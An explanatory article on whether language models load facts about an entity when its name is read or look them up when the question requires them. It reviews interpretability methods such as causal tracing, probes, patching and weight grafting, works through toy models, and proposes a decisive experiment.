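# Do language models load stored facts when an entity is named, or look them up when a question requires them?

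## What would it mean for a model to fetch a fact before it is asked?

A language model performs factual recall when it completes a text with a fact that the text does not contain. Given the words "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", a capable model continues with "German". The model learns the link between Merkel and German during training and stores it in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. Many researchers have studied where in the weights such links are stored, which is a separate question from when a link takes effect as the model works through a text.

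By the end of the name "Merkel", a model's internal state may already contain her language, party, profession and birthplace, whether or not a question about them follows. Or the name may yield little more than a marker of who she is, with "German" appearing only after the model reads "mother tongue". In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model enriches an entity with recently learned information immediately or recalls that information "just-in-time before a prediction".

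In this example, the entity (many papers say "subject") is Angela Merkel, the relation is mother tongue, and the attribute, the value of that relation for that entity, is German. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with published weights and at most about eight billion parameters, completing short sentences built from templates. Larger models may use different mechanisms, as Nief and colleagues caution about their own results.

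### The grid of positions and layers

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most chatbots since. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose it splits the example into the seven tokens "Angela", "Mer", "kel", "'s", "mother", "tongue" and "is". (The actual split varies by model.) The token at position 3, which completes the name, is the last entity token. Position 7 is the final position, from which the model predicts the next token.

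At every position the model starts from a vector, a list of numbers, that depends on the token alone. A stack of layers then updates the vector step by step, and the vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, has 28 layers, so the example gives a grid of 7 columns and 28 rows: 196 hidden states, on top of the seven starting vectors. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who studied GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2, write the update as

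$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where x is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, a is what the layer's attention sublayer adds, and m is what its MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer adds.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each of the several heads in an attention sublayer assigns a weight to the current position and to every position before it, takes a weighted mixture of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the current hidden state. This is how information about "Angela" reaches position 3, where the vector for "kel" alone could belong to the end of "nickel". The MLP works on each position separately. Since both sublayers add to what is already there, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the running total at a position as a communication channel between layers,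 where whatever one layer adds stays until another removes it.

Most accounts also place the bulk of the stored facts in the MLP. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix of weights, suppresses weak results with a nonlinear function, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives the idealised example of "Michael Jordan plays". Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix responds to the two names together, and the second adds vectors that stand for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

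A fact can be in a model's weights without being in a hidden state. With Merkel as the example instead of Jordan, the association from Merkel to German is always in the second matrix, even while the model processes a soup recipe. But "German" is in a hidden state only if something has triggered the association at that position in that text. Beckmann compares this to the philosophical distinction between dispositional belief, which a person has even while thinking of something else, and occurrent belief, which is active at the moment.

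This picture is simplified, because it gives each feature its own neuron, whereas trained models spread features over many neurons. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) credit earlier work with establishing the crucial role of MLPs but still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. We do know that each layer has its own weights and applies them at every position, which affects when a model can fetch a fact. A matrix that turns Merkel into German at position 3 also operates at position 7, but whether it has the same effect there depends on whether information about Merkel has reached position 7 by that layer.

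"Early" can therefore mean at an earlier position in the text, which is further left on this grid, or at an earlier layer, which is lower down. The dispute is mainly about position in the text, specifically whether "German" first appears in the column above the name or in a column further right.

Layers still matter, because attention in each layer reads what the layer below left at other positions. If "German" first appears at "kel" after layer 20, it can reach "is" at layer 21 at the earliest, and if it appears only after the last layer, it can't reach any other position. Some findings about timing concern only layers. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models of roughly three to eight billion parameters and found that, at the final position, the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the particular entity did. Because this result describes the order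 of events at a single position, it is equally consistent with a model that loads "German" at the name and one that does not.

"Before" here refers to dependence, meaning which tokens can have influenced which hidden states. It doesn't refer to clock time, because when a whole prompt arrives at once, the hardware computes all positions together, one layer after another. Layer 10 at "kel" and layer 10 at "is" therefore run at the same time.

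### What the question cannot influence

Each position in these models gives zero attention weight to later positions, so the text after "kel" cannot affect the column above "kel".

The starting vector at position 3 depends only on the token "kel". Layer 1 adds an attention term, which draws on positions 1 to 3, and an MLP term, which draws on position 3, so the result depends only on the first three tokens. The hidden states at positions 1 and 2 depend on even fewer. Layer 2 takes these states as input, so its output at position 3 also depends only on the first three tokens, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

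The hidden states at the name are therefore identical in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", "Angela Merkel was born in the city of" and "Angela Merkel laughed". If those states contain "German", the model loaded it without any influence from the question.

Companies that run models for customers use the same property to save money. For each token, a server stores the keys and values, the vectors through which attention makes a position available to later ones, and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. *Prompt Cache* (2023) notes that this does not affect accuracy, because attention at a position depends only on what precedes it. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, checked this on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, by loading saved keys and values and letting the model continue. All 24 tokens it generated matched those of a run from scratch. The scores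 for the next token differed by at most 0.02, which Zhang attributes to floating-point arithmetic.

This argument shows that whatever information the model has at the name is independent of a later question, but it takes an experiment to find out whether that information includes "German". The argument also applies only when the name comes before any hint of the question. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first and can affect everything the model computes at the name, as can several worked examples about languages at the start of a prompt. Finally, the argument holds only for standard attention. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a design that keeps updating the keys of earlier tokens with information from later ones.

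### What early loading costs

A standard transformer takes no extra time to work out Merkel's party and birthplace when a sentence needs only her language. It spends the same amount of computation on every token, as Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixture-of-Depths*, so all the layers run at "kel" whether they add ten attributes or none. Other designs vary the computation per token. Some let a token leave the stack of layers early. In the design Raposo and colleagues built, a router picks which tokens a layer processes, and the rest pass through unchanged. Their best variant did this at every other layer and processed only 12.5 percent of tokens there.

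Early loading takes up room in the hidden state. Elhage and colleagues liken the hidden state's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect them to be in heavy demand. In their example of a 50-layer model, the layers below the midpoint have about 100 times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions to carry their results. Every attribute loaded at "kel" competes for that space with information that helps predict the next token.

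It is harder to say how tight the space is in practice, since vectors can hold a surprising amount. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which one vector per entity holds the summed codes for all its attributes, and a small MLP decodes them. The researchers designed those vectors by hand, so the construction proves that such packing is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

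Early loading also requires that the weights encode the association in layers that run at the name and are low enough in the stack for later computation to use the result. Training could produce this arrangement either because it helps the model predict later words, which researchers call pre-caching, or as a by-product of predicting the next word.

### Two accounts and their mixtures

On the early-loading account, the model writes Merkel's attributes into the hidden state at the last token of her name, whether or not a question follows. Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps that fit this account. First, MLPs in the early layers add many attributes at the name (enrichment). Next, information about the relation moves to the final position. Finally, attention heads, mostly in the upper layers, move the requested attribute from the name to the final position (extraction).

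Under the on-demand account, the column above "kel" holds little more than what is needed to tell Merkel from everyone else. Her identity moves to a position that the relation has also reached, and only the two together trigger the weights that encode "German". This can happen in an MLP at "is", or slightly earlier at "tongue". It can also happen in an attention head, because heads apply their own weights to the information they move. Such a head reads Merkel's identity at one position and writes "German" at another.

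| Account | At "kel" | At "is", before the answer appears | Source of "German" at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early loading | Merkel's identity, plus German, politician, Hamburg and so on | The relation, mother tongue | The hidden state at "kel" |
| On-demand retrieval | Merkel's identity | The relation, then her identity | Weights that act once the relation has arrived |

Few researchers would now argue that models only load facts when an entity is named, or only look them up when a question requires them. Nief and colleagues trained four models on invented film credits, then ran the original models with the newly trained weights switched in only at chosen positions. Switching them in at the name and at the final position restored nearly all of the new knowledge. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough by itself. Both routes therefore exist, at least for facts learned this way.

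A model might combine loading and lookup in several ways. It may divide the work by attribute, so that "Merkel" brings up politician and German at once, while the subject of her doctorate is retrieved only when a question requires it. "German" may also be weakly present at the name and become much stronger after the model processes the relation. Or both routes may supply the same attribute at the same time, and the model adds their contributions. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, argue for a version of this third possibility, with several independent mechanisms each contributing to the correct attribute. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) supports a similar view for facts that change over time, where the model has to use a stated date to select among several stored answers. Those answers compete partly at the entity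 and partly at the final position, and the two contributions roughly add. If recall usually works this way, finding "German" at the name does not establish that the answer came from there.

A similar question arises for facts supplied by the prompt rather than the weights, such as which objects are in which box after a series of moves. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found no sign, at the last token of the prompt, of a running record of every box. The model assembled the contents of one box once the query specified which one. This resembles on-demand retrieval, but the information was already in the prompt, so the result does not carry over to facts such as Merkel's mother tongue, which the model can get only from its weights.

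### Editing, monitoring and failures of recall

If a model loads a fact when it reads the name, an engineer who corrects that fact by changing a few weights in the lower layers should alter the answer to every later question that draws on it. But if a second route looks the fact up again further along, the edit leaves that route intact, and the two routes then push towards different answers. Even a successful edit is hard to interpret, because Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Geva and colleagues, could change a fact by editing weights in places other than those where the standard methods located it. Agarwal suggests that edits at different depths may affect different stages of recall, but does not test this.

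The timing also affects what an observer can learn from a model's hidden states. If the model loads facts as soon as it reads a name, someone could look for what it has stored about that person by inspecting the hidden states at the name's position, without asking a question. If it retrieves facts only on demand, the same inspection would find almost nothing, even if the weights stored many facts about the person. A positive finding also needs care, because information can be present at a position without controlling what the model writes. Agarwal urges anyone who builds monitoring tools to keep this distinction in mind.

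A model can also fail to produce a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that a model's parameters demonstrably encode but that a direct question doesn't elicit, and argues that letting the model write related material first can help. If the model loads facts when the entity is named, the failure happens at the name, and rewording what follows won't recover the fact unless the model has a second route to it. If the relation triggers a lookup, the failure happens in that lookup, and rewording might recover the fact.

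A model may fail to use a fact because of the layer where it appears, as well as the position. *Before the Word* (2026) summarises an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024) on two-step questions, where the answer to the first step is the entity the second step asks about. The models identified this intermediate entity in early layers and took the second step in later ones. When the researchers copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, this corrected up to 66 percent of the previously wrong cases. Plausibly, the information was present but appeared too late for the layers that could have used it.

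## What evidence would tell early loading from on-demand retrieval?

Two small models could store the same facts about two people: Anna was born in Rome and plays the piano, and Ben was born in Oslo and plays the violin. Model A writes both attributes into the hidden state when it reads a name. Model B writes only an identity code there and looks up the attribute at the final position. Both models complete "Anna was born in" with "Rome" and "Anna plays the" with "piano", so researchers can't distinguish them by their answers. Researchers have to look inside the models, and several standard methods return the same result for both.

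### Two models with the same answers

Each hidden state in these models is a list of eight numbers: two for identity (Anna, Ben), two for relation (birthplace, instrument) and four for the answer (Rome, Oslo, piano, violin). "Was born in" counts as a single token, so the prompt has two positions, the name and the final position. Both models start with (1, 0; 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0) at "Anna" and (0, 0; 1, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0) at "was born in". After three layers, they use the last four numbers to score the possible next words.

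In model A, the layer 1 MLP responds to Anna's identity by adding 1 to the slots for Rome and piano. In layer 2, an attention head that responds to the birthplace relation copies the two city slots from the name's position to the final position. Layer 3 adds nothing.

In model B, layer 1 adds nothing. A head in layer 2 copies everything at the name to the final position, where Anna's identity joins the birthplace relation. The MLP in layer 3 then adds to the Rome slot the amount

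$$\max(0,\ \text{Anna} + \text{birthplace} - 1)$$

This comes to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at the final position and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the name, because no relation has arrived there. Similar neurons handle the other facts.

| Hidden state | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At "Anna", after layer 1 | (1, 0; 0, 0; 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0; 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| At the final position, after layer 2 | (0, 0; 1, 0; 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0; 1, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0) |
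| At the final position, after layer 3 | (0, 0; 1, 0; 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0; 1, 0; 1, 0, 0, 0) |

### Reading the state at the name

The logit lens applies the output step, which normally follows the last layer, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. At "Anna" after layer 1, it gives Rome and piano a score of 1 each in model A and gives every word 0 in model B. Both results are correct, but the result for model A depends on the model keeping its attributes in the slots that the output step reads. If model A kept them in another code and the attention head translated them on the way to the final position, the lens would return zeros even though the model had loaded the attributes. Geva and colleagues, who relied on the lens for much of their evidence about the name, acknowledge that it only approximates what a state encodes, especially in early layers.

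A probe is a small, separate classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict, say, a person's birthplace, so it doesn't depend on the output format. Given the states at "Anna" and "Ben", a probe finds the Rome and Oslo slots in model A. It also succeeds on model B, but only by learning during its own training that the Anna slot goes with Rome and the Ben slot with Oslo, so the fact is in the probe and the state holds only the name. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a state preserves its input without loss, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

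"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" measures how much a probe memorises by giving every word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an earlier language model. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. The two probes do about equally well on the real task, but the first could have got most of its score by memorising words.

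A more direct check for facts about people is to test the probe on someone who was not in its training data. Suppose both models store facts about many more people, each with their own identity slot, and the probe trains on everyone except Anna. In model A, the probe still reads Rome from her state because the Rome slot means the same thing for everybody. In model B, her identity slot was always 0 in the probe's training data, so the probe can only guess. This check needs care with real names, because "Giovanni" suggests Italy whatever the model has stored.

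*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe shows only that a linear readout cannot find the property at the chosen point.

### Changing the run

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another. Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the entity, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They used a window because information can also cross in a layer next to the blocked one. In the toy models, blocking this attention in layer 2 makes both fail, because model A loses Rome and model B loses the identity it needs for its lookup. So knockout can show that something necessary passed from the name to the final position in those layers, but not what it was.

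Activation patching has a similar problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a patch traces whatever differs between the two prompts, and Anna and Ben differ in identity as well as in both attributes. If Ben's state after layer 1 replaces Anna's, both models answer "Oslo", because the patch carries the Oslo slot in model A and Ben's identity in model B. A patch from before layer 1 also gives "Oslo" in both models, because the layers above then process Ben's identity as usual.

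One of Agarwal's results is good evidence that information about the entity reaches the final position late, but it doesn't show that the model loads facts early. Patching the state at the entity switched the answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases from the earliest layers on, while patching the final position in the earliest layers switched it in about 2.4 percent. Agarwal concludes that the information is available early but moves late, and calls this "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". But in the earliest layers the state at "France" is little more than the word "France", so patching it should also switch the answer if the model looks facts up on demand.

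Copying only the four answer slots would distinguish the toy models, because model A would output "Oslo" while model B would still output "Rome". In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which directions in the state correspond to those slots, so researchers train a search to find them, and the search can go wrong.

This can happen in model B, whose attention head copies the answer slots at the name even though they are always empty. Suppose the search finds a direction that lies half in the identity slots and half in the city slots. Patching along it moves Anna's identity halfway to Ben's and, as a side effect, writes −½ into the Rome slot and +½ into the Oslo slot. At the final position, the lookup adds ½ to each city, which makes Rome 0 and Oslo 1. Patching the whole state gives the same result, so a researcher might well conclude that model B stores cities at the name.

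*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this kind of illusion, in which a patch activates a normally dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that its interpretation is disputed. They attribute much of the problem to how the search is trained, since training usually rewards a bigger change in the output. In one published case, a single learned direction scored 109.8 percent on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100. They advise comparing every learned patch with a whole-state patch at the same place. That's sensible, although it wouldn't catch the toy example, where the two effects are equal.

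Another method freezes the entity's state. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) copy the state after a chosen layer into all later layers at the same position. They look for the earliest layer at which they can freeze the state and the model still answers correctly. If "Anna" stays frozen at its starting vector, model A fails because the additions from layer 1 never reach the attention head, but model B still answers "Rome".

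This test would be quite informative for single-token names. With "Angela Merkel", though, even model B would need a layer or so to bring "Angela" to the last entity token, so freezing the state before then would break it as well. Hochman and colleagues find that the entity usually needs no further processing after the early to middle layers, and they take this to mean that the attribute is available by then. But a finished identity code would produce the same result, because the other positions keep running all their layers and can look up the attribute there.

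The weight swaps of Nief and colleagues require two copies of a model, one from before it learned the facts and one from after. In the toy example, the earlier copy has the same attention heads but lacks the MLP neurons that store facts about Anna and Ben. Using the later weights only at the name gives "Rome" for model A and no answer for model B, while using them only at the final position gives the reverse. The swap doesn't erase what earlier layers computed, so we can trace the change in the answer to the weights used at the chosen position.

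Weight swapping works only for facts that a model learned in additional training. Mixing old and new weights can also disrupt the model, which then sometimes puts most of its probability on common words such as "the". Partly for this reason, Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five predictions.

An attention head that itself turns Anna's identity into Rome falls between models A and B. It applies one matrix at the name, which produces the value vector that later positions read, and another at the final position. Rome could therefore be in that value vector even if the logit lens shows no trace of it in the hidden state. Nief and colleagues compute the keys and values at each position with whichever weights they use there, so they would attribute part of such a head's computation to the name.

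| Method | Model A | Model B | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the name | Rome and piano | Nothing | Yes, if attributes are in the output format |
| Probe, tested on people from its training | Rome | Rome | No |
| Probe, tested on new people | Rome | A guess | Yes, if names give no hints |
| Attention knockout from final position to name | No answer | No answer | No |
| Patching Ben's whole state at the name | Oslo | Oslo | No |
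| Patching Ben's answer slots only | Oslo | Rome | Yes, if the slots are known |
| Freezing the name at its starting vector | No answer | Rome | Yes, for single-token names |
| New weights at the name only | Rome | No answer | Yes, for newly learned facts |
| New weights at the final position only | No answer | Rome | Yes, for newly learned facts |

### Backups and counterweights

Deleting the layer 1 MLP at the name makes model A fail and leaves model B unaffected, but deletion can mislead when a model uses both routes. Suppose model C adds the results of the two routes, and each route adds 1 to the score for "Rome". Deleting either one lowers the score from 2 to 1, and the model still answers "Rome". Someone who deleted only the route at the name would conclude that model C looks everything up, and someone who deleted only the route at the final position would conclude that it loads everything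 early.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions for this reason. In an intact run of model C, breaking one route doesn't change the answer. In a broken run, restoring either route brings the answer back. If a model needs both parts together, breaking either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Recording scores as well as answers also helps, because breaking one route halves model C's score for Rome even though its answer stays the same.

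A route might also become active only when another one fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied factual recall and found that knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but noisy and incomplete compensation for single attention heads across ordinary training text. So if a model gives the same answer after a deletion at the name, it could be using a lookup that plays no part in normal runs. Hochman and colleagues raise the same doubt about the alternative computation paths they found, which the model may not use when nobody intervenes.

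Recent work suggests that some of this compensation involves no backup. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened the main signal in four models of seven to nine billion parameters as the models classified statements as true or false. The contribution of most downstream components they tested changed linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Many of these components opposed the main signal even in the unmodified model, and their opposition shrank as the signal weakened.

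Suppose early loading adds 3 to the score for Rome, and a later component always subtracts a third of what it receives, leaving a net score of 2. Deleting the early route removes the 3 but also the subtraction of 1, so the measured loss is only 2. The experiment understates early loading's contribution, and the shortfall looks like evidence of a second route that doesn't exist. Ahmad and colleagues did not study when models load facts, so how much this kind of subtraction distorts the results of deletions at an entity's name is an open question.

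### When the relation comes first

When the relation comes before the name in a prompt, on-demand retrieval can look like early loading even with a good method. Model B would show this if it had another head in layer 2 that copied an earlier relation to the current position. With the prompt "The birthplace of Anna is", the relation would reach "Anna", the layer 3 MLP would fire there, and a logit lens would find Rome at the name after layer 3. But model B would still look up facts only when it had a relation, which this prompt supplies early. Rome would also appear at "Anna" too late for any other position to read it, so the model would produce its answer with a second lookup at "is".

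This affects existing evidence because most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put the relation before the entity. Other earlier context can have the same effect. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* found that the state at the last entity token becomes specific to the year in the prompt and favours the answer valid in that year. One way to distinguish early loading from on-demand retrieval is to check the state for attributes that the question doesn't require. In the reversed prompt, model B's state at "Anna" contains Rome but not piano, whereas model A's contains both.

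### Decodable, used and computed here

Papers on factual recall often go from showing that an attribute can be read at the name to concluding that the model retrieves it there. This step combines three separate findings. The first is that the attribute is decodable, so an outside observer can recover it from the model's state at the name. The second is that the model uses it, so changing the attribute in that state would change the answer. The third is that the weights operating at that position computed the attribute, rather than it being copied from elsewhere.

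Information can be decodable without being used. When the prompt asks for Anna's birthplace, model A still has "piano" in its state, but this doesn't affect the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows the same thing in small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover the nesting depth, a distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack, which is the one that has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the attention link to the top bracket made performance collapse.

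Models can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. If language models behave similarly, a failed probe at an entity's name doesn't rule out that the model uses information there.

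It is harder to establish whether a position computed a fact, because a patched state carries the results of every layer below it. Patching Ben's final-position state after layer 3 into Anna's run makes both toy models answer "Oslo", even though model A received the city from the name in layer 2 and model B computed it at that position in layer 3. Nief and colleagues say they swap weights mainly because a patch can't show whether a component extracts a fact or passes it along.

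*All for One* (2025) reports that when models add or subtract three numbers without writing out the steps, each position first does only general preparation. In a few middle layers, the positions send their information to the last token, where the model does the calculation on the actual numbers. Changing the state at one of the numbers would change the result, even though the model never computed a sum at that position. In factual recall, an entity's name could likewise supply an input for work done later.

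### A decisive experiment

Within one model, identity and attributes always change together, because replacing Anna with Ben changes both. A decisive experiment would keep the name and change the fact, which requires two models. Researchers could take one partly trained model and continue training two copies of it on nearly identical text that includes thousands of invented people. The text for one copy would say that Anna was born in Rome, and the text for the other would say Oslo. Birthplaces would differ in this way for half of the people and match for the other half. Researchers would choose the birthplaces at random so that they couldn't be predicted from the names.

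Each test prompt would start with the name, so that nothing before it suggests a relation. The researchers would then insert the Rome model's state at "Anna" into the Oslo model's run on the same prompt. Both states represent the same person, so the answer should change to "Rome" only if the first model had loaded the birthplace. If the second model looks up the birthplace later, the answer will still be "Oslo". A model that uses both routes would split its score between the two cities, and the split would measure how much each route contributes. Both routes still receive an input, so the swap is less likely than a deletion to trigger a backup mechanism.

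Repeating this at every layer would show when the birthplace arrives at the name. Swapping weights would show where the model computed it. One run would use the Rome model's weights at the name and the Oslo model's everywhere after it, and a second run would do the reverse. The relation words would need a separate test because a lookup can happen there too. A probe tested on new people would also help show which attributes are present but don't affect the answer.

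The people whose birthplaces agree in both texts serve as a control. Swapping states or weights between the two copies should not change the answers about these people. If it does, the copies differ too much for the comparison to work. Keeping the copies similar requires teaching the facts late in training, and models may retrieve such facts differently from facts that appeared throughout training. Researchers could also split the copies at several earlier points and see whether the balance between the two cities shifts.

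## How much about an entity is loaded by the time its name has been read?

Early loading became the usual account of factual recall because several kinds of experiment point to the last token of the entity's name. The first was causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They wanted to correct individual facts in GPT models by changing a few weights, and they used tracing to choose which weights to change (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024, *Factual Association*).

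### Restoring part of a damaged run

Causal tracing compares three runs of the same prompt. The first is a normal run in which the model answers correctly. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of the entity's name, which makes the correct answer much less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers reset one hidden state, or the output of one sublayer, to its value from the normal run. The indirect effect of that component is

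$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{German}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{German})$$

Suppose the noise cuts the probability of "German" from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one MLP output at "kel" raises it to 0.4. That MLP's indirect effect is then 0.3. Meng and colleagues averaged such effects over many prompts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* credits them with identifying the middle-layer MLPs as the main store of facts about entities.

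Restoring a whole hidden state brings back Merkel's identity along with any attributes. Restoring a single MLP output is more specific, but a name such as "Angela Merkel" has several tokens, and the MLP might only be combining them into a code for one person. Causal tracing therefore shows that the answer depends on something the model computes at the name, but not whether that something is "German".

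The editing method that followed, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one MLP layer so that it produces a new output for a chosen entity. For example, Meng and colleagues changed the output for the Space Needle so that the model would place it in Paris. So the rest of the model can use a location that an MLP supplies while processing the name, although an unedited model may get the location in some other way.

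### Counting attributes in the hidden state

Geva and colleagues directly examined the state at the name. They applied the logit lens to the last entity token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They also collected the words in Wikipedia paragraphs about each entity, leaving out common words and word fragments. Their attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear among the words collected for that entity.

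In both GPT-2 and GPT-J, the rate at the last entity token rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the final position. For the pianist Ferruccio Busoni, GPT-J's top tokens after layer 22 of 28 included "music", "piano", "composition" and "violin". For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "NFL" and "quarterback".

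Some of these associations could come from the tokens themselves, since "piano" might already sit close to "Busoni" in the starting vectors. Geva and colleagues therefore calculated the attributes rate for those vectors too. The best single token in each name averaged 19.3 percent in GPT-2 and 28.6 percent in GPT-J, and the mean of all the name's tokens gave only 4.1 and 11.5 percent, so the layers must add the remaining associations. To find out which sublayers add them, the researchers deleted the updates from either the MLPs or the attention sublayers at the last entity token over ten consecutive layers. Deleting early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of 48 by about 88 percent, while deleting attention updates cut it by less than 30 percent.

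Many of the words in these lists are unrelated to the question in the prompt. Some prompts put the relation before the name, which could explain why one attribute is present but not why dozens of others are. The lists are therefore good evidence that GPT-2 and GPT-J load a broad range of associations at the name.

The attributes rate is weaker evidence that models load specific facts, because it counts related words whether or not they are true of the entity. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attribute needed to complete the prompt was usually not at the top either. When an attention sublayer later delivered the right answer to the final position, that answer's average rank in the entity's own state was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks can inflate such an average,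 so the typical rank may be better. Still, the state at the name often seems to contain the answer only weakly, or in a form that the logit lens can't read.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the model needs this enrichment. They replaced the entity state used by the attention sublayers with a less enriched one from an early layer. The share of prompts in which attention delivered the answer fell by up to half. The layers in between evidently add something useful, though attention still delivered many answers without it.

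### From an athlete's name to a sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a single relation in more detail by asking how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. By removing parts of the model and checking what still worked, they isolated five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. These layers could reliably produce the sport from only the two tokens of an athlete's name.

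This part of the model doesn't receive the relation being asked about, so its output can't depend on the question. For sports, at least, Pythia's weights can map a name to an attribute without any other information. This is some of the most direct evidence for early loading, but it covers only one model and one attribute, which is the main reason most of these people are famous. The result may not hold for the same athletes' birthplaces.

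The researchers couldn't work out how the five layers do this. In a later post in the series, the team at Google DeepMind argues that there may be little to find, because memorised facts have no general rule behind them. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. A neuron might output 3 for James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge only because those values help the right sport come out highest when the outputs of thousands of neurons are added together. If that is right, the sport may not appear in the hidden state at any single step. It would build up over several layers, and halfway through, the state would hold a partial sum with no simple meaning.

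Names contain a few clues to the sport. The team could predict it from the last name token's starting vector somewhat better than an uninformed guess, and the cultural origin of a name might also help. But the model did much better than the team thought such clues would allow.

### Which attributes are there

If loading were complete, a simple decoder might recover any attribute from the state at the name. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this with linear maps, one for each relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give the form of such a map as

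$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

where s is the hidden state at the last entity token, o is the state from which the model predicts the answer, β is a scaling factor and b is a constant vector. The matrix W comes from the model itself. For a handful of example entities, the researchers calculate the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in s change o, and then take the average. A map is faithful to the extent that it gives the same answers as the full model.

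Faithfulness varies widely between relations. Kowshik and Feucht report that the maps worked very well for the gender that a model associates with an occupation, and less well for the chief executive of a company. When Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B, the map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5 percent of the time, and the map for a person's father agreed 7.5 percent of the time.

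A high score suggests early loading. If a map estimated from eight other countries produces "Paris" for France, the state for France probably contains its capital in a format that countries share. The map passes through the model's later layers, so it could include some of a later lookup. But a lookup specific to France should hardly react to small changes to the states for Spain or Japan, so a map built from those countries would miss it. A low score is harder to interpret because the attribute could be either absent or present in a nonlinear form.

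Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness with prompts that listed eight solved examples of the relation before the name, so the model could infer the question before it reached the entity. The hidden state might then contain the capital because the model had inferred from the examples that it would be needed.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to change the model's answers. They inverted the map for musical instruments, calculated how Miles Davis's state would have to change for the model to answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", and added that change. According to Kowshik and Feucht, this worked slightly better than replacing his whole state with that of a guitarist such as Cat Stevens. So the direction the map identifies affects the answer, although it might also carry part of a musician's identity, as in the earlier toy example of a misleading patch.

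*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports a version of the probe test in which the researchers trained linear probes on the last entity token and tested them on entities outside the probes' training data. They tested three models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters on a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, keeping only the facts that each model could recall. Probes at the best layer ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers.

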